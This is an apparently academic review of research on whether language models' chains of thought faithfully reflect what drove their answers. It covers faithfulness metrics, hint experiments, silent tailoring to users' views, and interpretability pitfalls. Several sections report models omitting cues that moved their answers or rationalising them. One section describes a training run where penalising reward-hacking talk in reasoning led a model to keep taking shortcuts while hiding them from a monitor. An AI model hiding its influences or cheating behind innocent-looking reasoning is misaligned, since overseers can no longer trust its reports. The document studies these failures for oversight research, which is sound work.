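An evaluator who knows why a model gave its answer can check whether a test identifies the true explanation. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such cases by editing the facts stored in a model, so that the capital of France is Berlin in one version and London in another. Both versions should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second.

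A good test should give the Berlin explanation a higher score than the London one when applied to the Berlin model. Zaman and Srivastava call the rate at which it does so causal diagnosticity. For $n$ pairs of explanations,

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

where $d_i$ is 1 if the true explanation scores higher, 0 if it scores lower, and 0.5 if the two tie. Random scores would give 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava tried six tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The tasks were checking facts, counting the objects in a category, answering multi-step questions, and completing analogies. The table leaves out the analogies because the edits for that task often failed and they consider the results unreliable. Each cell gives the figure for Qwen, then the figure for Gemma.

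| Test | Fact checking | Object counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP on the chain | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

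The filler tokens test did best overall and was the only test that reliably beat chance on every task with both models. Several others did worse than chance on some tasks.

Filler tokens succeed for a simple reason that makes the result less impressive. A row of dots is much the same whichever explanation it replaces, so $\hat z'$ hardly differs within a pair. Suppose the Berlin model gives "No" a probability of 0.95 after the Berlin explanation, 0.85 after the London explanation and 0.60 after the dots. The scores are 0.35 and 0.25, and the true explanation scores higher because the model is more confident after a statement that agrees with its beliefs. This shows that the test can detect a clash between an explanation and the model's beliefs, which is useful, but not that it can detect reasoning the model wrote and then did not use.

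Simulatability scored at chance for a different reason. This test measures whether an explanation helps a smaller model guess the answer to the same question, and both explanations point to "No". Asking instead whether Berlin is the capital would distinguish them, since only the Berlin model should say yes. Mayne and colleagues do ask about a second case, so the result does not count against their measure.

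The experiment also supports using probabilities to grade explanations. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, the score for the filler-token test fell from 0.83 to 0.50 on fact checking with Qwen. A yes-or-no result often gives both explanations the same score, whereas probabilities can still rank them.

The main edits were statements placed in the prompt, so the "belief" was often something the model had been told. Zaman and Srivastava repeated three tasks with a method that edits the weights, and found significant differences only on fact checking. They also wrote most of the explanations themselves so that each one mentioned the edited fact. The framework cannot assess tests that require the model to write a new explanation after each change, which rules out many input tests.

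### Training a model to pass one test

If several tests measure the same property, a model that improves on one should improve on the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this with a procedure called FaithMATE. The procedure samples several chains of thought for each question, scores them with one test, and picks out the best and worst. It then trains the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst, and applies all the tests to the trained model. The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

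Training a model on one of Lanham and colleagues' four tests improved its score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions. If the tests were unrelated, we would expect improvement in about half the cases, so the link is modest. Training on the adding-mistakes test worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a model scores well on paraphrasing when its answer stays the same, but scores well on the other three tests when its answer changes.

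The link between these tests and unlearning was stronger. Training on one of the four improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on unlearning improved the contextual scores, including CC-SHAP, in 47 of 55 (85%). Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as the more reliable training target. Since the two success rates are almost the same, the support for that recommendation depends on the size of the gains. On the logic questions, training on filler tokens achieved 79% of the unlearning gain from training directly on unlearning, while training on early answering achieved only 23%.

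All the gains were small, averaging 0.02 when the model learned from pairs of chains and 0.013 when it only imitated the best ones. Combining two trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B had a larger effect, raising its early-answering score from 0.12 to 0.38 on OpenBookQA. But its paraphrasing score, which should be close to zero, moved from −0.02 to −0.04.

Scores on several tests could also rise together because the reasoning agrees better with the answer, even if it is no more faithful. Sun and colleagues found that most of the gains shared by several contextual tests came from this agreement. In one example, Qwen chose a spa trip as good for health but wrote in its chain of thought that spas are mostly about aesthetics and stress. After training, it wrote that a spa trip implies rest, which the question had described as healthy. The new reasoning supports the answer better, but the model may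 have chosen the spa trip in the same way both times. Sun and colleagues do not claim to have verified that any of the tests is valid.

A developer who trains against a faulty test may learn to exploit the fault. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2024) showed this for explanations that highlight words. A simple method that encoded the answer in its highlights could raise its scores on one set of measures without limit, even though the designers of those measures meant them to detect such encoding.

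### A measure that ranked two models backwards

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines a faithful reasoning chain by how information flows from the prompt to the answer. The chain should determine the answer (sufficiency) and contain everything in the prompt that bears on the answer (completeness), and changing the chain should change the answer (necessity). Sufficiency here is a property of the reasoning, whereas the deletion test of the same name applies to highlighted words.

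One of their measures of necessity blocks the answer's attention to the chain, so that the model has to answer from the prompt. It then computes how far the probabilities of the possible answers have moved:

$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid P)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the chain and $A$ the answer. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if blocking the chain makes no difference, so a larger value should mean the model depends more on its reasoning. Another measure uses gradients to find what share of the answer's sensitivity is to the chain's tokens.

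To check the measures, Jia and colleagues took difficult science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four leading language models judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. They judged that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the gradient measures and the measure of sufficiency. On KL-Nec, DeepSeek scored as more faithful, and the difference was statistically significant.

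Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and cannot be trusted by itself. They also found that a related measure of completeness is erratic when the model's confidence in its answer is extremely high. The experimental setup may be partly responsible. If a hint in the prompt is enough to produce an answer, blocking the chain will have little effect, even if the chain includes a statement that the model followed the hint.

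The comparison is also weak evidence for the measures that ranked the two models correctly, because a worthless measure has an even chance of doing the same. The standard itself is open to dispute. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

### Evidence that could decide between the tests

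Agreement between tests can't show which of them to trust, since they may share a fault. Human labels have the problem that Jacovi and Goldberg described. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares metrics with human labels and finds that knowing the model's answer was wrong helped to predict whether people had labelled its reasoning unfaithful. Models may reason less faithfully when they are wrong, but people may also confuse bad reasoning with unfaithful reasoning.

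More convincing labels would come from tasks where the output shows how the model produced it. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Sacramento". It almost certainly used California as an intermediate step, so a chain of thought that names Texas as the state can be labeled unfaithful without anyone judging how it reads.

In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) built 13 tasks on this principle and labelled 3,066 chains of thought from 10 models. Most existing metrics performed close to chance, and they got worse as the chains got longer. The best metric for whole chains had an AUROC of 0.70, meaning it would rank a random faithful chain above a random unfaithful one 70% of the time. A different metric was best for single steps, with an AUROC of 0.59. Neither worked well in the other setting, and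 both required a lot of computation. These results are the strongest evidence against relying on current scores, because the labels do not depend on any of the metrics tested.

Researchers can also plant the fault that a test is supposed to find. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, work out which earlier steps each step of a chain logically needs, and measure how much the other earlier steps help the model predict it. If step 3 follows from step 1 alone, but the model is much more likely to write step 3 when step 2 is present, the model has a dependence that is not visible in the chain's logic. When the researchers deliberately introduced such hidden dependence, the measure responded as intended. Unlike the human labels, the measure was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct.

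A decisive comparison would apply tests from all four families to the same model-written chains, with faithfulness labels based on how the task or the model was built. It would include pairs of chains that reach the same answer, one faithful and one not, so that a test could not succeed by detecting wrong answers. It would also require each test to work on tasks not used to tune it, since the best metrics so far have not carried over from one setting to another.

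Explanations of hiring decisions would still be difficult to test, because a "Yes" or "No" shows almost nothing about the steps that led to it. An employer could instead train a copy of the screening model to favour members of a chess club, so that the reason for some verdicts is known, and collect the copy's explanations. The employer should not use a test on the real model if it gives high scores to explanations that omit the chess club when membership decided the verdict.

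## Whether a model's stated reasons match what moved its answer

An employer has to train a copy of a screening model to plant a preference for chess-club members in it. Researchers can influence a model's answer more easily by adding a cue to the prompt. If the cue changes the answer, they know one thing that moved it and can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the cue. Much of the debate over chains of thought is based on experiments like this.

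### How a hint experiment works

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) uses a typical version of this test. A model first answers a four-option multiple-choice question. The researcher picks one of the wrong options at random, say C, and asks the question again with a hint that points to it, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model gave another answer before and now chooses C, its answer counts as influenced by the hint. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the reasoning from the second run and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

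$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced cases}}$$

Suppose the hint changes the answer on 100 of 500 questions, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 40 of those 100. The acknowledgment rate is 40%. The other 400 questions are excluded because nothing shows that the hint affected their answers.

The drawback of dropping them is that a model would score 100% if it mentioned every hint it received, including the ones it ignored. Some cases counted as influenced may also be accidents, because small changes to a prompt can alter an answer, and a random switch to another option would land on C one time in three. Reasoning that leaves out the hint would then be accurate but still count as a failure.

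### The early findings

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models cues that a reader might not notice. One prompt opened with worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter on the new question, and accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36%. The models argued for the wrong options in detail without mentioning the pattern.

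In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted models' chains of thought and found that how much the answers depended on the written reasoning varied widely by task. On three of eight sets of questions, writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, but on a set of algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time. On most tasks, larger models depended less on what they had written, presumably because they can work out more of the answer before writing anything.

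None of these models had been trained to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint to test two models that were. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. When further training rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, they used the hints more, but in most settings they acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

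In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in prompts with no bias deliberately inserted. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered "Yes" to both questions, or "No" to both, with a coherent argument each time. If a model consistently favours one word on such pairs, that bias is probably producing the answer and the argument is a justification for it. The rate of this pattern was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

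Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost faultless on paired questions but acknowledged only a quarter of the hints. These results are compatible because paired questions reveal only biases that make a model contradict itself. A screening model that always favoured the longer résumé would choose the same applicant regardless of order, so it would pass even if its reasoning never mentioned length.

### Five rates for the same model

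Young tested the six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. The rate also varied widely by kind of hint. It was 79.4% for an answer key obtained without permission, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a false reminder that the model had given the same answer before.

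DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, an updated version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may all have contributed. Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a specialised reasoning model. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with helpful or harmful hints.

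| Study | Cue | Share that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds of hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Hints in the prompt | 59% |
| Young | The same six kinds, worded more explicitly | 74.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Harmful hints | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Helpful hints | under 2% |

A headline rate such as 39% evidently depends on the model, the cue and the judge. The judge matters even more for single hints than for the totals that *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* compared. For the hint that gave the professor's opinion, the rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3% when Young used a classifier that accepted any phrase such as "the professor said".

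A model's reasoning can also mention an influence that its final answer omits. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A rejected applicant who receives only the final answer could miss an influence that the employer would find in the reasoning.

### Cues that arrive through tools

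An AI agent that screens applicants may read emails and documents through software tools, so a cue need not be in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the cue's location affects what models write. In one scenario, the model receives a question about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with material that reveals the user's politics. That material is either a plain summary or a raw source such as an email chain, and it appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

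The study asks for more than a mention of the cue. The reasoning has to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. If CFR is the share of answers that follow the preference, and VCR is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, the rate of silent tailoring is

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR}\,(1-\text{VCR})$$

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision to do so in 80% of them, the model tailors its answer without saying so in 10% of all cases. If the reasoning states that decision in only 20%, the figure is 40%.

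All 15 models tested (4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters) stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

"Following" a preference here means only agreeing with it. Overall, 43% to 58% of answers agreed, and a model picking one of the two sides at random would agree about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only cases where the same model took no firm position without the cue, but some of the silent agreement may still be coincidence. The comparison between channels is more reliable because the cue was worded identically in both.

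### The case against treating reasoning as an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, conclude from such evidence that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's output. The paper first appeared in 2025, and the November 2026 revision sets four conditions for a faithful chain:

- Causal relevance: the written steps matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would affect the answer.
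- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the reasoning, and not from an ulterior factor that the reasoning covers up.
- Completeness: the chain discloses every critical cause, though it need not describe every internal operation.
- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or law.

The last condition, soundness, fits badly with the others because a faithful account of poor reasoning would contain the error. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this, yet still call the four conditions jointly necessary. Their case is stronger without soundness, since a model that follows a hidden hint already breaks the conditions on dependence and completeness.

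Barez and colleagues trace unfaithful chains of thought to how transformers compute. Asked for 24 divided by 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise the eight times table and carry out a division, all at once in different components. A written chain describes steps in sequence, so it usually covers only one of these routes. The routes can also replace one another, which would explain why deleting a written step often leaves the answer unchanged. Barez and colleagues note that much of this evidence comes from small models. It shows why a chain is likely to leave something out, but it does not show that the chain must omit the cause a reader cares about.

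They also collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 to see whether researchers overlook the problem, and had GPT-4o classify the papers' claims about interpretability. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. The share was 40% for medicine (14 of 35) and 38% for autonomous robots and vehicles (14 of 37). Both samples are small, but the researchers checked those classifications by hand.

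The paper proposes that researchers and developers not treat a chain of thought as sufficient for interpretability without further verification, that they test its faithfulness with rigorous methods, and that they report the results whenever they claim that a chain explains a model's decision. Barez and colleagues still want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and for monitoring models, so their position is milder than the paper's title suggests.

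Some critics reply that people also rationalise, and that it is unfair to hold models to a higher standard. Barez and colleagues answer that in important matters we check people's accounts against documents and other evidence. They add that training can teach a model to conceal its aims, and that researchers can inspect a model's activations in a way that nobody can inspect a person's thoughts. An employer could also rerun a screening model on the same résumé with a different name, but could not repeat the test on a human recruiter who remembers the first version.

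### Whether models are incapable of explaining themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes the stronger claim that an explanation comes from another run of the model and can't reflect the activations and parameters behind the first answer if that run has no access to them. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe, and proposes that a chatbot warn users that it can't explain its own behaviour.

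The argument depends on the claim about access, which is doubtful for a transformer that writes from left to right. While the model writes the explanation, its attention blocks draw on activations at the positions of the question and the earlier answer. Later text does not change those activations, so the model still has access to some information about the process that led to the answer. Experiments are needed to test whether it uses that information to give a true report. Binder and colleagues found that models can learn to predict some of their own behaviour better than another model can.

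The contrast with other methods is also less sharp than Sarkar suggests. The paper lists LIME among the explanations grounded in a model's mechanism, but LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME differs from a self-explanation because it includes a procedure that compares the explanation with the model's behaviour. One could also apply such a procedure to a written reason.

Some models acknowledge most of the hints that moved their answers, which is also weak evidence against the claim that models in general cannot report what moved them. The evidence is weak because the hint is in the prompt, so a model could name it as a likely influence, as an outside reader might, without knowing anything about its own processing. Sarkar is right that asking a model for its reasons does not guarantee a report of the process. The warning label would be more accurate if it described the explanation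 as unchecked.

### The reply that an omission is not a falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every unmentioned hint as evidence of unfaithfulness. A short text can't include everything that happened in a network, so what it says may be true even if it leaves out an influence. Suppose a screening model recommends an applicant mainly for her experience, but would not have recommended her without a famous referee. Reasoning that discusses only her experience is incomplete, but it does give the main reason for the recommendation.

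They first repeated the usual experiment on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in formatting tags, or black squares marking an option. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains influenced by the hint didn't mention it. They then applied other tests to these chains. Replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. At least half of the eligible chains for Llama 3.2 3B passed a test that made the model forget individual steps.

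These additional tests offer limited reassurance. In an earlier comparison by the same authors, the yes-or-no version of the dots test did no better than chance on fact checking with one model. The forgetting test leaves out cases in which the chain changed the answer. Both tests can show that the text or its content matters to the answer, but not that a reader could learn from the text what moved the answer.

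The language model that judged whether chains mentioned the hint was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated both tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Sixteen attempts to mention the professor

If a model leaves out a hint because it has to be selective, other attempts at the same question might include it. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 chains for each question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. If $n$ chains remain and $c$ of them mention the hint, the chance that a random set of $k$ chains contains at least one mention is

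$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over questions. For the professor's opinion, this reached about 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 chains. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for the tags and the squares.

The 90% is the chance that at least one chain in a set mentions the hint, not the share of chains that mention it. Suppose 32 chains remain for a question and only 4 of them, or 12.5%, mention the professor. A set of 16 then has a 95% chance of including at least one mention, but a user who reads a single chain will usually not see one. The paper attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but this experiment gave the models more attempts without making any chain longer.

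Zaman and Srivastava argue that the method doesn't merely pick out occasional lucky chains, because the score rises steadily with more attempts and does so only for some hints. But the formula can't give a lower score for a larger $k$, so the curve will rise for any hint that models sometimes mention and stay nearly flat for one they almost never mention. The experiment does show that Gemma can put the professor's influence into words, but not why most attempts don't.

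### Influence that passes through the text

The reply's best evidence separates the effect of the hint itself from the effect of the reasoning written under it. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains that the model writes for each. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

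$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added and the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out and the old reasoning is replaced with the reasoning the model wrote when it saw the hint. If the probability is 0.10 at the start, 0.30 with only the hint and 0.45 with only the new reasoning, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35.

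With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains did not mention the hint. For Llama 3 8B, it exceeded the direct effect on two of the datasets. The direct effect was generally larger when the tags revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was larger for the black squares. The reasoning text therefore helped determine the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already settled on. However, when the hint was in the tags, the reasoning of the larger Qwen 3 32B made the hinted answer less likely.

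But a model's reasoning can pass on an influence without disclosing it. Suppose an applicant's name leads a screening model to write that she lacks leadership, and that sentence leads it to reject her. The name's indirect effect through the reasoning would be large, because the sentence affects the verdict. Yet someone reading the sentence would attribute the rejection to a lack of leadership and have no reason to suspect her name. For an employer checking for discrimination, this may be worse than a chain of reasoning with no effect, since it would score well on tests of whether the text affects the answer.

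Barez and colleagues respond briefly that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. The two papers disagree less about the facts than about whether an explanation must be complete to be faithful. Barez and colleagues require completeness, while Zaman and Srivastava treat it as a separate property.

### Reasoning the answer needs, and reasons written for it

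Some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing down intermediate results and using them to reach the answer, as a person does in long multiplication. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also describes "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) studies how problem difficulty affects a model's reliance on its written reasoning, by inserting errors into that reasoning and checking whether the model carries them forward.

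A chain can also contain both kinds of text. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, a few lines later without comment. The step helped organise the solution, but the number that produced the answer did not come from it. Extra text may even help whatever it means, since some models trained with meaningless filler tokens can solve problems they otherwise fail.

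In other cases the model starts from the answer. Barez and colleagues cite an example that Lindsey and colleagues traced inside a Claude model. The user gave a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that a cosine came to 0.8, the value needed to reach 4, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion, in the opposite order to its written steps. In the 36 plus 59 example, by contrast, the model gave its account of carrying the 1 only after answering.

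The distinction limits what the hint experiments can show. A model can answer many of their questions with little or no written reasoning, and a hint makes reasoning even less necessary. The low rates should not be applied to a long proof or a complex program, where the model relies more on what it writes. A yes-or-no verdict on a résumé looks closer to the hint experiments. The model can probably reach it without writing anything, so its written reasoning can more easily differ from what caused the verdict.

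### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A model may stop disclosing its behaviour in its reasoning if training punishes the disclosure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

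Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

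In a comparable run that no longer exposed the reasoning to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and not part of any production model, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But Baker and colleagues (2025) found an effect in the same direction. When a monitor of the models' reasoning helped determine their reward, the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and continued to cheat.

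A need to be brief doesn't easily explain this, because the model mentioned most of its shortcuts at the start and fewer as training penalized disclosure. The decline also means that a developer can't measure a model's faithfulness once and rely on the result after further training.

### What would settle the dispute

No experiment can decide whether a "faithful" explanation must be complete. An employer can avoid the word and ask whether the model's stated reasoning would have revealed that the applicant's name affected its answer. The remaining disagreement is about why models leave such causes out, and the two explanations lead to different predictions.

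If models omit hints for brevity, a model given ample space and asked to list everything that affected its answer should name the hint on most single attempts. It should name the same hint much less often when the hint was present but had no effect. If it names the hint equally often in both cases, it is probably just repeating the prompt. If it keeps omitting hints that changed its answer, lack of space is not the reason. The standard experiment doesn't include ineffective hints for comparison, so even an acknowledgement rate of 90% wouldn't show whether the model knows what influenced its answer or habitually mentions hints.

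Researchers would also have to know the route the model took. Zaman and Srivastava say that researchers need controlled settings, in which the active route is known, to tell a partial account of one route from an account that leaves out another. Barez and colleagues propose linking written steps to activations, then changing those activations to see whether the later steps and the answer change. They would then train a second model on pairs of chains, one that the model used and one that only looks plausible, so that it could tell them apart with less work. The second model would have to succeed on new kinds of prompt to show that it had learned more than the style of the examples.

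The test should include causes that nobody planted, because developers can train models to acknowledge familiar hints. Researchers could reuse the 63 résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study on which race or gender changed the model's verdict without the model mentioning it. They could ask the model to list everything that influenced its verdict on each of these résumés and on 63 others whose verdicts did not change, then compare how often it names race or gender in each group.

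## Whether explanations drawn from the mechanism pass the same tests

Barez and colleagues hope to settle disputes about written reasoning by changing a model's activations and observing the effect. This only works if claims about activations are more reliable than the reasoning they are meant to check. Input attributions lost credibility when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and some of the heat maps barely changed. Researchers can test methods based on a model's internals in a similar way, by checking whether they give convincing results where there is nothing to find.

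### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. They found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. A scan measures many points, and if each of 10,000 points has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will produce one. Researchers who don't correct for this can mistake false alarms for brain activity.

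*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. One of its examples uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a text, such as its sentiment, from a model's activations. The researchers gave film reviews to a version of the language model BERT whose weights were all random, so it had learned nothing. A probe still predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance.

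Correcting for the number of tests would not remove this result. A random network's activations still depend on the words in a review, so they differ between a text containing "awful" and one containing "superb". The probe learns that difference from its labelled examples.

The paper's remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and count how often a copy does as well as the trained one. If $B$ is the number of copies and $m$ of them score at least as high as the trained network, then

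$$p = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 copies do as well as the trained network, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 copies are enough to bring $p$ below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them does as well.

On sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. A third test tried to predict places' latitude and longitude from a small model's activations for their names. Much of the geography was already in the word embeddings, and the trained layers added only a little. These results show that a probe's accuracy mixes what the model worked out with what was already in the input. They don't show that the information is missing from the trained network.

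### Present but not used

Even a probe that beats every randomised copy shows only that information is present. Suppose a screening model holds two numbers, $g$ for the applicant's gender and $e$ for experience, and computes the logit for "Yes" as $0 \times g + 2 \times e$. A probe could read the gender perfectly from $g$, yet changing $g$ would never change the verdict. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs make this criticism of probes, and add that a sparse autoencoder's feature may help reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit of the computation.

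A probe therefore can't support the claim that a model discriminates. It can still help researchers find a candidate direction, which they then alter to see whether the model's verdict changes.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Interventions can show whether a model uses the information it contains, but several incompatible explanations may pass the same intervention test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data determine a single value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of an explanation that is not identifiable. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two components $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1.

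Keeping only $A$ and setting $B$ to zero reproduces every output, as does keeping only $B$ or keeping both. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, and no sensible preference can break it because the two are interchangeable. A further experiment can distinguish the candidate circuits. If a researcher sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only $B$ predicts 0. Of the candidates, only the circuit with both components correctly predicts the output under every such change.

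Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ties in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for the two cases where one input is 1 and the other is 0.

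They found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly on its own, and an average of about 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps. They also tried Geiger and colleagues' stricter swapping test, in which changes to an algorithm's variables must match changes to the network. Two different algorithms passed with perfect scores, fitting the network in 159 ways in total.

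The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, though the decline levelled off after four functions. This gives some hope for language models, which use the same neurons for a huge number of tasks. But GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when others fail, so large models have redundancy too. Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

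The swapping test also has a weakness, because its result depends on how someone maps activations to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. A sufficiently powerful mapping can itself carry out the algorithm. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, such as the rotation that Geiger and colleagues learned. A good score then depends on the assumption that models store their variables linearly, which the test does not establish.

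### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first states which questions about the model the explanation must answer, what forms it may take, and how to count its errors. If $q$ is a question such as "what would the output be if $A$ were 1?", the error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{the model's answer to } q,\ \text{the answer that } e \text{ predicts})\big]$$

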